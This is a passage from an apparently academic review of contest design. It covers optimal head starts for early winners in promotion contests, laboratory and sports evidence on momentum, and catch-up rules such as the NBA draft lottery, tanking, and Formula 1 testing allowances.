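If both quarters are neutral, the second doesn't help the firm pick the better agent. If the same agent wins both, the firm promotes the agent it would have chosen after the first. If each agent wins one, the results cancel out, and the firm may as well promote the first winner.

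Giving the first winner a head start makes the second result useful for deciding whom to promote. If the agent who lost the first quarter wins the second despite the head start, the firm should promote that agent, because this win is stronger evidence of ability than the rival's win on even terms. If the first winner wins again, the firm keeps its first choice, although the head start makes the second win weaker evidence than the first.

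Meyer finds that the organization should always favor the leader in the last round. In earlier rounds, it should do the same if suitably biased rankings give it as much information as exact margins would. In other settings, the best early bias may help the early loser, or favor one of two workers whom the organization rates equally. This bias may even reduce the favored worker's chance of promotion, because a win with help counts for less and a loss despite help counts heavily against the worker.

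### How large should the head start be?

Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022), in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, calculate the best head start to give the first-round winner in a two-round contest. In the simplest form of their model, a contestant's score in each round is their ability plus luck, and the higher score wins. The two contestants' abilities differ by h. The first-round winner gets a head start of β in the second round, and whoever wins that round gets the job.

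Let G(y) be the probability that the difference in luck between the contestants is less than y. The abler contestant wins the first round with probability G(h). Their chance in the second is G(h + β) if they won the first and G(h − β) if they lost it. The firm therefore chooses the abler contestant with probability

S = G(h)·G(h + β) + [1 − G(h)]·G(h − β)

The best head start satisfies

G(h) / [1 − G(h)] = g(h − β) / g(h + β)

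where g is the probability density of the difference in luck. The left side gives the odds that the first winner is the abler contestant. The right side compares two ways in which the second round could end in a draw once the head start is included. It shows how much likelier a draw is if the first loser is abler than if the first winner is.

When the two sides are equal, a draw in the second round cancels the evidence from the first and leaves the firm indifferent. If the firm still preferred the first-round winner after a draw, it would also want to give that contestant the job after a very narrow loss, so the head start would be too small. If it preferred the first-round loser after a draw, the head start would be too large.

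Suppose the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the ability gap is 0.5. The abler contestant then wins the first round with probability 0.69, or odds of 2.24 to 1. The right side of the condition equals e^(2hβ), which is e^β for this gap. The best head start is therefore the natural logarithm of 2.24, about 0.81.

The abler contestant then wins the second round with probability 0.90 after winning the first and 0.38 after losing it. Overall, the firm picks the abler contestant with probability 0.74, up from 0.69 under neutral rules. A contestant who loses the first round but wins the second is the abler one 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when the second round is neutral.

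A firm that knew the exact margins could add up both scores and choose correctly with probability 0.76. The head start gives the firm about three quarters of what it could gain from exact margins. The firm misses the rest only because it doesn't know the first-round margin. The biased ranking in the second round shows whether the first loser's margin exceeds the head start, which is all the firm needs to know about that round.

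| Ability gap | Best head start | Chance of choosing the abler, neutral rules | With the best head start | With exact margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.691 | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.841 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.977 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The best head start hardly changes over this range, so a firm can choose a good one without knowing the ability gap. Using a head start of 0.80 in every row would lower the chance of a correct choice by less than 0.0003. Drugov and colleagues find that a similar rule of thumb captures most of the possible gain under many other distributions of luck. It works less well when luck is close to uniformly distributed and the second round depends more on ability than the first does.

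The firm should also give a larger head start if the first round reveals more about ability than the second. With normally distributed luck and a small ability gap, the best head start doubles to 1.6 if ability affects the first score twice as strongly as the second.

### Why the head start stays positive when luck dominates

As the ability gap approaches zero, winning the first round becomes almost pure luck, so it might seem that the firm should treat both contestants alike in the second.

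But the second round also becomes less informative, at the same rate. With normally distributed luck and a small gap h, a first-round win adds about 1.6h to the log odds that the winner is more able. Losing the second round by a margin of β subtracts 2hβ. The two cancel out when β is about 0.8, however small h is. Without a head start, a contestant could lose the first round, narrowly win the second and get the job, even though the evidence would slightly favor the rival.

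With a gap of 0.1, the head start improves the chance of a correct choice by only 1.2 percentage points. That can still be worthwhile if small differences between contestants have large effects in the job. Drugov and colleagues note that leadership style or managerial vision may have little effect on performance in a junior job but matter a great deal at the top. They mention Kodak, whose chief executive Kay Whitmore drew criticism for lacking a rival candidate's foresight about digital photography.

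### Why early luck counts for more than late luck

With normally distributed luck and almost equal abilities, the first winner gets the job 79 percent of the time under the best head start. A contestant who is lucky in one round and unlucky in the other gets it 58 percent of the time if the good luck comes first and 42 percent if it comes second.

With exact margins, the order of a contestant's lucky and unlucky rounds wouldn't matter. Adding up both scores is the same as giving the first winner a head start equal to their winning margin. The first winner would then get the job 75 percent of the time, and a contestant with one lucky and one unlucky round would have an even chance.

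A firm that sees only the ranking has to give every first-round winner the same head start. With normally distributed luck and almost equal abilities, the best head start equals the average winning margin, 0.80, so narrow winners get more than their margin and clear winners get less. The extra help for narrow winners changes more results than the missing help for clear winners, because small differences in the second round are more common than large ones.

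In the 2026 version of their work, Drugov and colleagues prove that early luck counts for more whenever extreme luck is no more common than under a normal distribution, and under some distributions where it is slightly more common. Under the first condition, they also show that the first winner's advantage grows as the firm's measurements become coarser. They therefore expect early luck to matter most in management, where performance is hard to measure. They cite Lazear's finding that firms pay managers by measured output a tenth as often as they do operatives.

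Career data don't yet show how large this effect is. Employees who get an early raise or promotion are more likely to get another later, but this may be because they are more able. Drugov and colleagues note that American evidence favors this explanation, while Japanese evidence suggests that early promotion itself leads to faster promotion later.

### What changes when contestants choose their effort

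When Drugov and colleagues add effort to each contestant's score, the best head start stays the same, provided the contestants know no more than the firm about who is abler. The contestants then make equal efforts in each round, so their efforts cancel out. The less able contestant doesn't obscure the difference in ability by working harder.

If the contestants have a better idea of who has more ability, the favorite works harder in the first round. If the favorite wins that round, they have both higher ability and the head start, so the second round is lopsided and neither side tries very hard. If the favorite loses, the rival's head start offsets the ability gap, so the second round is close and both sides try hard. Winning early therefore saves the favorite effort later. An early win is less attractive to the underdog because it leads to the close second round.

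The first result is then better evidence of ability, so the firm should give a larger head start. Suppose the job is worth 1, an effort of e costs e²/2, abilities are almost equal and both contestants know for certain who is more able. By the paper's formula, the best head start rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the first winner's chance of getting the job rises from 79 to 81 percent. The contestants' knowledge helps the firm choose, but it also increases the effect of early luck on who gets the job.

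A firm that wants the abler contestant also isn't tempted to break a promise to favor the first-round winner, because it still has a reason to favor them after that round. Drugov and colleagues let the firm set the head start after the first round, without committing to it beforehand.

The same head start can even be best for both aims. In the 2026 model, this happens when abilities are almost equal and the contestants don't know who is abler. With normally distributed luck and the same cost of effort in both rounds, a head start of 0.80 yields 30 percent more effort than a contest in which only the second round counts.

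### Advantages tied to identity

Some early luck comes from a contestant's background, gender or ethnicity. Drugov and colleagues model it as a known addition, unrelated to ability, to one contestant's first-round score. The other contestant works harder in the first round and makes up part of the difference, but never all.

A win against a disadvantage is stronger evidence of ability than a win with an advantage. If the firm may take identity into account, it should therefore give a larger head start to a disadvantaged first winner. Suppose the advantage is worth 0.5 after the agents have adjusted their efforts, abilities are almost equal and luck is normal:

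| Rule | Head start if the advantaged agent wins first | Head start if the disadvantaged agent wins first | Advantaged agent's chance of getting the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same head start for both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Head start depends on identity | 0.51 | 1.14 | 52% |

The table leaves out an effect on effort. When the initial advantage and the ability gap are both small, a rule that depends on identity makes the disadvantaged agent work harder relative to the rival, which further reduces the advantage. Such a rule therefore improves selection and makes the outcome more equal. A firm that knew the exact margins could do even better by subtracting the advantage, so that it no longer affected who got the job.

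Drugov and colleagues use this result to question John Roemer's proposal to apply equal opportunity to entry into a career, such as admission to medical school, and non-discrimination to the final selection. A final selection that ignores identity can pass on an early disadvantage that nobody has corrected.

When competition intensifies, either because the job becomes more valuable or because effort becomes easier, the favorite's extra effort grows and the firm should trust the first result more. Ordinary early luck therefore becomes more persistent. An advantage tied to identity can become less persistent, however, because the disadvantaged agent also responds more strongly.

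### Is it fair to reward early luck?

A critic might object that favoring early winners lets luck shape careers. In a field experiment on applications to the US National Science Foundation, Cole and colleagues concluded that luck, such as which reviewers an applicant gets, determines about half of the outcome. Winning one grant can also help an applicant win the next.

Drugov and colleagues reply that a lasting effect of early luck is compatible with trying to give positions to the most able, and may be unavoidable. Their reply is supported on accuracy, because a head start for the first-round winner helps the firm pick the abler contestant. If the firm instead held two neutral rounds and tossed a coin whenever each contestant won one, then with an ability gap of 0.5 the first-round winner would get the job 79 percent of the time, and the abler contestant would get it 69 percent of the time.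 With the best head start, the first-round winner gets the job 82 percent of the time and the abler contestant 74 percent. Most of the persistence comes from counting the first round at all, and the head start adds little.

Accurate selection can justify using the first result, but it can't show that the person chosen deserves a much larger income. When abilities are almost equal, the winner of the first contest is nearly four times as likely as the loser to get the job, even though the firm's choice is hardly better than a coin toss. If the firm can measure how much a contestant wins by, it can choose more accurately and give early luck less weight.

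The reply also doesn't cover every kind of luck critics have in mind. Drugov and colleagues cite studies of professional hockey players and chief executives whose careers benefited from being born just after a cutoff date for their age group. A coach or teacher knows the children's birthdays and can allow for them. The paper's own reasoning about known advantages implies that an older child's early win should earn a smaller head start than a younger child's.

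### Fixed ability and fresh luck

In all versions of the model, ability is fixed and the head start only changes who wins the second round. But the paper's examples include law firms that assign their best mentors to the strongest juniors and universities that give research grants to professors who publish well. Such help probably also builds skill. An early winner may then become the abler candidate because of the help, which gives the firm another reason to favor early winners. However, the second-round result no longer shows who would have been better with equal help, and the firm might have gained more by training the loser. The model can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

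The model also assumes that luck in the second round is independent of luck in the first. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, show how selection can go wrong without this assumption. They simulate an industry of 50 firms in which each new firm has an even chance of being highly skilled. In every period, new firms replace the 10 percent with the lowest performance.

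If each firm keeps the same luck for as long as it survives and extreme luck is common, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then falls back toward one half. Firms that have survived for 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than those that have survived for 20, because only extreme performers last that long, and under these conditions extreme performance reflects luck more than skill. When Denrell and colleagues instead draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. A sales manager who leaves the same agent in the better territory for both quarters faces the problem of persistent luck, because the second result largely repeats the luck of the first.

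## Do early winners keep winning in experiments and in sport?

First-round winners often win the second round too, but this alone isn't evidence of momentum, because the better contestant is more likely to win both rounds. Suppose one of two sales agents is better and wins each quarter with probability 3/4, regardless of earlier results. The winner of the first quarter then also wins the second 62.5 percent of the time (3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4).

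An early winner may win again because they are better, because the score gives them more to gain, or because winning changes their confidence. The theory of the best-of-three contest covers only the effect of the score. It predicts that the winner of the first match wins the second with probability 3/4, and that both players are equally likely to win a deciding third match. To test these predictions, researchers have to rule out differences in ability and then separate the effect of the score ("strategic momentum") from the effect of winning on a player's state of mind ("psychological momentum").

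### Bidding in a best-of-three contest

*Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) took skill out of the contest by letting participants buy their chances of winning. Each of 108 students at Chapman University played 20 best-of-three contests against randomly chosen opponents. The winner of each contest received 100 experimental francs, worth four US cents each. In each match, both players paid a bid of their choice between 0 and 100 francs, and a computer then drew the winner, with a higher bid giving a better chance.

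One group played the standard Tullock series. A second group also received 25 francs for each match they won. A third group received the same match prizes, but luck mattered more (bids were raised to the power of 0.4). Mago and colleagues chose these numbers so that the leader and the laggard had the same amount to gain from the second match. If winners of the first match still did better in this version, incentives could not be the reason.

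| | One final prize | With match prizes | Match prizes and more luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's bid in match two, predicted | 14.1 | 22.0 | 7.5 |
| Leader's bid in match two, observed | 28.5 | 37.0 | 24.4 |
| Laggard's bid in match two, predicted | 4.7 | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| Laggard's bid in match two, observed | 23.5 | 28.1 | 23.3 |
| Leader's chance of winning match two, predicted | 75% | 63% | 50% |
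| Leader's chance of winning match two, observed | 61% | 58% | 51% |
| Bids in match three by the winner and loser of match two, observed | 33.2 and 31.7 | 40.6 and 38.1 | 25.3 and 24.3 |

Leaders outbid laggards in the two versions where leaders had more to gain, and their bids did not differ significantly in the third. In the deciding match, the player who had just drawn level bid about the same as the rival, as the theory predicts. Winning one contest also had no significant effect on how much a player bid at the start of the next. Mago and colleagues conclude that players responded to incentives rather than to winning itself.

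The leader's advantage was much smaller than predicted, though. With one final prize, leaders won the second match 61 percent of the time instead of the predicted 75 percent. If the deciding match is even, the first winner takes the series about 80 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent in theory.

The main reason is that laggards didn't give up. In theory, a player who loses the first match cuts their bid from 16.4 to 4.7 francs. In the experiment, first-match bids averaged 22.2 francs, and laggards then bid 23.5. The two players together spent about 122 francs on a prize of 100, while the theory predicts 64. Mago and colleagues suggest several explanations, including mistakes, a wish to win for its own sake and a feeling of commitment after earlier spending. Players who had bid more in the first two matches also bid more in the third. Overbidding declined with practice but was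 still substantial in the last five contests.

Even the 61 percent may overstate the effect of incentives. Participants' average spending per contest ranged from 11 to 128 francs, and heavy bidders win the first match more often and probably bid heavily in the second too. Given how widely first-match bids varied, first winners probably outbid first losers by nine or ten francs in the first match, before anyone was ahead. In the second match, the gap was only five francs. The version with more luck can't rule out this explanation, because heavy bidders win less reliably when luck matters more. The deciding match can't rule it out either, since both players have won once by then.

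Match prizes raised effort, as predicted, but each franc spent on them increased bids by only about 0.5 francs, compared with about 0.6 in theory.

### Typing against an equal opponent

Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, paired students who had performed about equally well in an earlier round, and told them so, to remove differences between players in a task that requires skill. The 438 students, from two Australian universities, competed for $20 by typing strings of 20 characters backward. Each match lasted up to ten minutes, and players who stopped early saved half a cent per second.

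Descamps and colleagues compared winners and losers who had the same chance of winning their matches. A player's chance equaled their share of the strings the two opponents completed, and a computer then drew the winner using those odds. If two players in different matches each had a 55 percent chance, one could therefore win and the other lose through luck alone.

Simpler comparisons would have been misleading. Winners of the first match completed more strings in the second than losers did, but they may have been better typists to begin with. Comparing how much each player improved would tend to understate any benefit of winning, because a player who wins the first match has often had an unusually good round and falls back to normal in the next. In the raw data, winners and losers improved by about the same amount.

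In the matched comparison, winning the first match raised a player's chance of winning the second by 20 percentage points. For equal players, that means a chance of about 60 percent after a win and 40 percent after a loss. Winners completed four more strings than comparable losers, worked nearly two minutes longer and typed faster.

To find out why, the researchers ran three other versions in which the roll of a die decided one of the matches:

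| Version | Participants | Effect of winning match one on the chance of winning match two | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard best-of-three | 116 | 20 points | 9 to 30 |
| Die decides match one | 104 | 5 points | −2 to 11 |
| Die decides match three | 106 | 8 points | 3 to 13 |
| Die decides match three, and players see both scores after match one | 112 | 4 points | −4 to 12 |

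When a die decides the first match, the leader hasn't earned the lead but still has more to gain from the second match. The theory therefore predicts that the leader will work harder, but Descamps and colleagues found no significant effect.

When a die roll decides the third match, neither player has to exert effort in it, and reaching it is worth half the prize to either player. The leader and the laggard therefore each gain half the prize by winning the second match. The theory predicts no momentum in this case, but first-match winners still did better than losers.

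In the last version, players saw how many strings each side had completed and what their chances of winning had been. The computer's draw therefore gave them no further information about who was stronger, and the effect of winning was no longer significant. Descamps and colleagues conclude that early winners do better because they take the win as a sign that they are stronger.

Players' reported confidence fits this explanation. In the standard version, winning made them about 19 points more confident that they would outperform their opponent in the next match, but it did not change the confidence of players who had seen both scores. In the standard version, ten extra points of confidence about winning were associated with about two more completed strings, although a win could also affect performance in other ways.

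So "psychological momentum" may be a poor name for what the experiment found, since someone who learns that they are probably stronger may have good reason to try harder. An early win can also mislead. In the model of *Success, Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (2026), it makes a newcomer more overconfident if the newcomer was unlikely to be very able before the win.

The evidence for learning is only suggestive. The effects in the last two versions were 8 and 4 points, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The test of incentives also does not rule out an effect of up to about 11 points.

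### Why the two experiments disagree

Mago and colleagues found an effect of incentives but none of winning itself, while Descamps and colleagues found the reverse. The difference in tasks probably explains part of this. Anyone can choose a number between 0 and 100, so winning a match by bidding isn't evidence of ability, and confidence can't make a bid of 30 francs more effective. Typing depends on skill and concentration, so a win is evidence of ability, and a confident player may also perform better.

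The incentives differed too. In the standard bidding contest, the leader had three times as much to gain from the second match as the laggard. In the typing experiment, a full ten minutes of work cost a player only $3. Counting money alone, the leader had at most $13 to gain and the laggard at least $7. The tedium of typing would widen this gap by an unknown amount. The typing experiment was therefore a weaker test of incentives.

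Participants may also have failed to think ahead. Descamps and colleagues tested this at one of the two universities, where participants solved an average of 2.2 out of four puzzles that require backward induction. Only 11 percent solved the hardest one. But those who solved more puzzles didn't respond more strongly to a lead. The groups in this comparison were small (22 and 36 people).

A later typing experiment supports the idea that the task matters. In *Momentum in contests and its underlying behavioral mechanisms* (Kubitz, Page and Wan, 2024), 297 participants competed in pairs of separate contests, with a new opponent and a new prize in the second. The result of the first contest gave them no strategic reason to change their effort in the second. To remove differences in ability, the researchers compared winners and losers who had the same score but faced opponents who did better or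 worse.

Winners of the first contest still did better in the second. The size of the win or loss made no detectable difference. Since the second opponent was a stranger, learning about a particular rival can't explain the result. Kubitz and colleagues think the best explanation is that winners come to care more about winning and losers come to care less. Mago and colleagues had found no such carryover between contests when participants only chose bids.

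### When a lead includes a real advantage

In these experiments, a lead changed the score but not how productive effort was. In the two-stage contest that Goel and colleagues tested, the lead was a head start, and it discouraged participants less than predicted, mainly because of how leaders behaved.

When one side has a head start worth a quarter of the prize, both sides are predicted to become 25 percentage points more likely to stop bidding. By the study's estimates, laggards became about 18 points more likely to stop, but leaders became no more likely to stop.

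The estimates for average bids are less clear. Second-stage bids seem to rise slightly with a small head start and fall below their usual level only when the head start is worth more than a third of the prize. With a head start of half the prize, the leader's average second bid should in theory fall by about 0.38 of the prize, but the estimated fall was only about 0.04. The study's measures of head starts and earlier spending together explain at most 2 percent of the variation in second bids.

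*Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage* (Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon, 2025) tested a win advantage over many rounds. Eighty students at the University of Alabama bought tickets in a series of raffles, each with a prize of 1,000 lab dollars (10 US dollars). After each raffle, the series had a 1/6 chance of ending. For half of the students, the winner could carry three fifths of the tickets they had just bought into the next raffle.

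In theory, an incumbent relies on the old tickets and buys fewer new ones, while the challenger buys more in the hope of becoming the incumbent. Once behavior settles down, the incumbent wins only about half the time, and total spending is slightly lower than without the advantage. The students behaved very differently:

| Average spending by both players | No advantage | Winner keeps three fifths of the tickets |
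|---|---|---|
| Later raffles, predicted | 500 | 452 |
| First raffle, observed in the first two series | 664 | 915 |
| Later raffles, observed in the first two series | 694 | 957 |
| First raffle, observed in the last two series | 627 | 1,192 |
| Later raffles, observed in the last two series | 644 | 1,038 |

Higher spending in the first raffle fits the theory, because the winner gets an advantage as well as the prize. The theory can't explain the higher spending later. Deck and colleagues report that the advantage discouraged challengers but incumbents retaliated. Both groups still spent more than players in the version without an advantage.

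This is strong evidence that favoring past winners can raise effort, at least among students in a laboratory. It doesn't support the theory's account of how much, because the theory predicted a small fall in effort in later raffles. The gap grew with practice, so initial confusion can't explain it. However, Klein and Schmutzler found no such gain, and Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmitt and others in which both players, not only the winner, could carry over past spending, and total spending fell.

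### Tennis, judo and basketball

Athletes have more experience than students and much more at stake, but researchers usually see only who wins and have to infer how hard each side tried. They also have to find rivals of equal ability.

Malueg and Yates (2010) studied best-of-three tennis matches between equally skilled players. Mago and colleagues report that Malueg and Yates found strategic momentum but no psychological momentum, the same pattern as in the bidding experiment.

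Gauriot and Page (2019) studied single points in tennis. According to Oxera's *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, they used only shots that landed within six centimeters of a line, assuming that players who can place the ball that close are of similar ability. Whether such a shot lands in or out is largely luck, but it can decide the point. Kubitz and colleagues cite the study as field evidence that success leads to more success. The method controls well for differences in ability, but a lucky point changes both the score and the player's confidence. Separating the two effects requires further evidence, such as whether winning a point matters more when the score gives the players very different stakes.

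Cohen-Zada, Krumer and Shtudiner (2017) compared judo athletes with the same number of past wins and losses. As Kubitz and colleagues describe the study, those whose most recent result was a win were more likely to win again, although the order of past results had no direct strategic importance. Gill and Prowse (2014) found in a laboratory experiment that women were more likely to perform worse after a loss, even in contests that were not strategically connected.

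A small deficit might also motivate competitors. Berger and Pope (2011) studied basketball teams that were slightly behind at half-time. Teams one point behind and teams one point ahead should be about equally good, since luck can easily decide such a small margin. Berger and Pope found that being slightly behind could improve later performance. One possible reason is loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

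Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023) retested the idea in four sports. Kubitz and colleagues cite this study in describing the evidence for such a benefit as mixed, so a coach or manager shouldn't count on it.

Even if the basketball result were reliable, it would not contradict the theory of the best-of-three contest. A one-point deficit at half-time is easy to make up and barely changes what either team has to gain from playing well. But a player who loses the first of three matches must win both of the others. Studies of small deficits therefore can't show how teams respond to large ones.

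Longer series give no clear support for momentum either. Descamps and colleagues list Ferrall and Smith's (1999) study of championship series in baseball, basketball and hockey among those that found no positive effect of past wins or found the opposite.

### How far the results apply to other rivals

The theory predicts the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. In the bidding experiment, leaders had an advantage in the second match, and players put the most effort into the deciding match, which was close to even. But a lead gave equal players odds of about 3 to 2 rather than the predicted 3 to 1, and laggards competed almost as hard as leaders.

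Catch-up rules raise effort partly by making a deciding match more likely. In Mago and colleagues' experiment with students, 39 percent of contests reached a deciding match under neutral rules, compared with the predicted 25 percent, so a catch-up rule would have less room to raise effort. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

The results are harder to apply to companies or governments that spend billions. Students risk a few dollars, often from money the experimenters gave them to cover losses. The average player in the standard bidding contest lost money. A firm that repeatedly spent more than its prizes were worth would eventually have to stop, so large rivals might behave more as the theory predicts. But they might also overspend for years if investors kept funding them.

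A lack of money could itself discourage early losers. A firm that loses an early round may find it harder to raise funds and may spend less even if it still wants to compete, while the winner may gain customers and revenue that pay for the next round. Mago and colleagues gave players enough money to bid well above the predicted amounts, partly because most models assume that competitors can borrow. Descamps and colleagues set aside the effect of success on resources, and a tennis player who wins the first set gets no extra resources for the second.

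Confidence may also work differently in firms, since a lift in mood that helps someone type faster for ten minutes may not affect a board that sets a budget once a year. Learning from results could matter more, because large rival firms often know little about each other's abilities, whereas the students in Descamps and colleagues' experiment knew that their opponents were about as good as they were. An early loss could persuade a firm that it is less able than its rival as well as behind, and an experiment with equal players can't measure how strongly the firm would react.

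## What happens when sports leagues handicap past winners?

Sports leagues have used catch-up rules for decades, so they provide evidence that laboratory experiments on contests so far have not. Helping losers usually makes an early win less valuable. In a league, it can even make a loss worth more than a win, depending largely on what the team can still win.

### The draft in American basketball

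Each summer, the 30 teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing from that year's new players in a draft. Teams with poor records get the early picks or the best chance of them. Each team has only five players on court at once, so one star can transform a team.

The best teams go on to the playoffs, which decide the championship. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs gains little by winning its last games, while losing may bring a better draft pick. Americans call losing on purpose "tanking."

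Until 1984, the worst teams in the league's two conferences tossed a coin for the first pick, and the other teams chose in reverse order of their records. Since 1985, the league has used a lottery and has changed the odds several times:

| Draft | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Third-worst team's chance | Tenth-worst team's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 14.3% | 14.3% | – |
| 1990 | 16.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
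| 2018 | 25.0% | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| 2019–2026 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 3.0% |
| 2027–2029 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.1% |

The reward for finishing one place lower has varied even more than these odds. According to *Why Losing is Winning in the National Basketball Association* (2003), falling from second-worst to worst added 1.5 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick in 1990 and 5 points by 2002.

### Do teams lose on purpose?

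In *Losing to win*, Taylor and Trogdon (2002) compared three seasons with different draft rules. They estimated each team's odds of winning a game from the venue, both teams' records so far, and whether either team had already been eliminated from the playoffs.

Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* summarizes the results. In 1983–84, under the coin toss, eliminated teams' odds of losing were about two and a half times those of playoff-bound teams, after adjusting for quality and venue. In 1989–90, when the worst teams had the best lottery chances, eliminated teams' odds of losing were more than twice those of playoff-bound teams. At these ratios, a team with an otherwise even chance of winning would have won only about 30 percent of its games after elimination.

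Taylor and Trogdon found no significant difference in losing between eliminated teams and other teams in 1984–85, when every team outside the playoffs had the same chance of the first pick. This is their most useful result because it suggests that eliminated teams don't lose more simply because their players lose heart, which should have happened in 1984–85 too.

Three seasons are a small sample, but *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (Price, Soebbing and colleagues, 2010) extended the test to every game from 1977 to 2007 and allowed for lasting differences between teams and seasons. It found the most deliberate losing in the seasons when the incentive to finish last was strongest. Hockey has a similar draft, and *Incentives to lose revisited* (Fornwagner, 2017) found that hockey teams also respond to the incentive to lose after they are eliminated.

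Gamblers also seem to believe that teams tank. Soebbing and Humphreys (2010), in *Do Gamblers Think That Teams Tank?*, studied 7,339 NBA games from the mid-2000s and found that bookmakers' predicted winning margins shifted by one to four points when a team had reason to lose. They describe the evidence that teams actually tanked as mixed. But actual margins vary about twice as much as predicted ones, and only about one team in twenty in their sample had already dropped out of contention, so a shift of a few points would be hard to detect in the game results.

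#### What a losing team gives up

Between 2013 and 2016, the Philadelphia 76ers traded away good players for draft picks and had three of the five worst seasons in their history. In 2015–16, they won 10 games and lost 72. *Should more teams “trust the process” of tanking?* (Minuci, Cardazzi and Johnson, 2025) compares the team with a weighted average of other teams whose earlier records and finances resembled Philadelphia's.

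They estimate that tanking eventually brought more wins and more operating income. After they discounted later gains for the wait, only the income gain was plausibly worthwhile. The team returned to the playoffs in its fifth season after the strategy began. Of the seven players it chose with lottery picks between 2013 and 2017, only Joel Embiid was still with the team in 2023–24.

So help from the draft is slow and uncertain, but losing seems to hurt a team's finances only a little. Minuci and colleagues point to revenue sharing between teams, which can keep a team profitable through years of losing. Their estimate rests on one team that found a future Most Valuable Player, and a less lucky team could easily do worse.

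### Did flatter odds change behavior?

In 2019, the NBA gave the three worst teams the same 14 percent chance of the first draft pick, and the early evidence was encouraging. In 2017–18, the six worst teams had used weaker and weaker combinations of their available players as the season went on, but this pattern disappeared in 2018–19.

The effect of the flatter odds is harder to isolate in later seasons. The Ringer (2025) reported that 23 of the 30 teams were still competing for playoff places with two and a half weeks left in the 2024–25 season. It credited both the flatter odds and the play-in, a short tournament for the last playoff places that is open to teams as low as tenth in their conference. The play-in could have kept most of those teams trying even under the old odds.

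The worst teams kept losing. The league fined the Utah Jazz $100,000 that month for repeatedly resting a star. In 2025–26, when an unusually strong group of players was due to enter the draft, five teams won fewer than 18 percent of their games after the mid-season break. That was more teams than in any earlier season, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery* says that arguably nine of the ten teams that missed the postseason tanked to some degree.

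The flatter odds removed the reason to finish last instead of third-last, but they left a large reward for finishing among the worst few. They also gave teams in the middle of the lottery a better chance of a top pick, so more teams could gain by losing. The record losing of 2025–26 shows that flattening the odds this much couldn't prevent tanking when the prize was large. It doesn't prove that the reform backfired, because the strong draft class alone would have made losing more attractive.

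### The 2027 lottery

On May 28, 2026, the team owners voted 29 to 1 for a system that makes the very worst records a disadvantage. It covers the drafts of 2027 to 2029 and puts 37 lottery balls in the draw:

| Regular-season finish | Teams | Balls each | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst | 7 | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% |
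| Losers of the play-in games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |

The draw now decides all 16 of these picks, and the worst team can fall to 12th. Under the old rules, the draw decided only the first four picks, so the worst team could pick no later than fifth.

Hoops Rumors (2026) lists further limits. No team can win the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row, and the league may worsen the odds or the draft position of a team it believes is tanking. Teams that trade a pick also can't arrange to keep it if it lands between 12th and 15th. Under this kind of clause, one place in the draft order can decide whether a team keeps its pick. Utah had such a clause in 2025–26 and would have risked losing its pick by winning too often. The league fined the team $500,000 that season over its use of two top players.

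A very bad team now has reason to win, since climbing out of the bottom three raises its chance of the first pick by half. But teams higher in the standings now have an incentive to lose. theScore's *7 takeaways and questions about NBA lottery reform* points out that a team falling from tenth to 11th in its conference raises its chance of the first pick from 5.4 to 8.1 percent. Its average pick improves from about 8.9 to 7.3, ignoring the rule that the three worst teams can pick no lower than 12th.

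In exchange, it gives up its place in the play-in, where a tenth-placed team has to win two games in a row to reach the playoffs. If both games are even, the chance of that is one in four. Some teams will prefer the third ball. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, considers this the biggest tanking risk in the new system.

On December 1, about six weeks into the first season under the new rules, Engelmann (2026) wrote in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline* that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. However, most tanking happens in the spring. As a better test than labeling teams as tankers or not, *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) suggests calculating how much one more loss on a given date would add to the value of a team's pick, then checking whether teams with more to gain lose more often. If teams also lose more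 at ranks where the lottery odds don't change, something other than the lottery is contributing to the losses.

The reform also reduces the help that the draft was meant to give the weakest teams, though it is unclear how much they were getting. *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (2026) classifies 12 of the 20 seasons from 2004–05 to 2023–24 as more stratified and the rest as less stratified. The league switched back and forth between the two both before and after 2019.

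### Testing limits in Formula 1

Formula 1 teams refine the shape of their cars in wind tunnels and computer simulations. The sport's governing body, the FIA, limits this testing, and since 2021 the limit has depended on a team's place in the championship. In 2021, the champion got 90 percent of the standard allowance and the tenth-placed team got 112.5 percent. In 2022, the FIA widened the range to 70 to 115 percent, with five percentage points between adjacent places.

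The standard allowance is 320 wind-tunnel runs in a testing period of about two months, but the champion gets 224 and the tenth-placed team gets 368. The previous season's standings set each team's allowance until the end of June, and the current standings set it for the rest of the year. Lower-placed teams get the extra runs quickly, but turning them into a faster car can take months.

A Formula 1 team that deliberately dropped one place in the standings would gain 16 wind tunnel runs per testing period but lose millions of dollars in prize money. Because every place carries prize money, a Formula 1 team always has something left to win, unlike a basketball team that has been eliminated from playoff contention.

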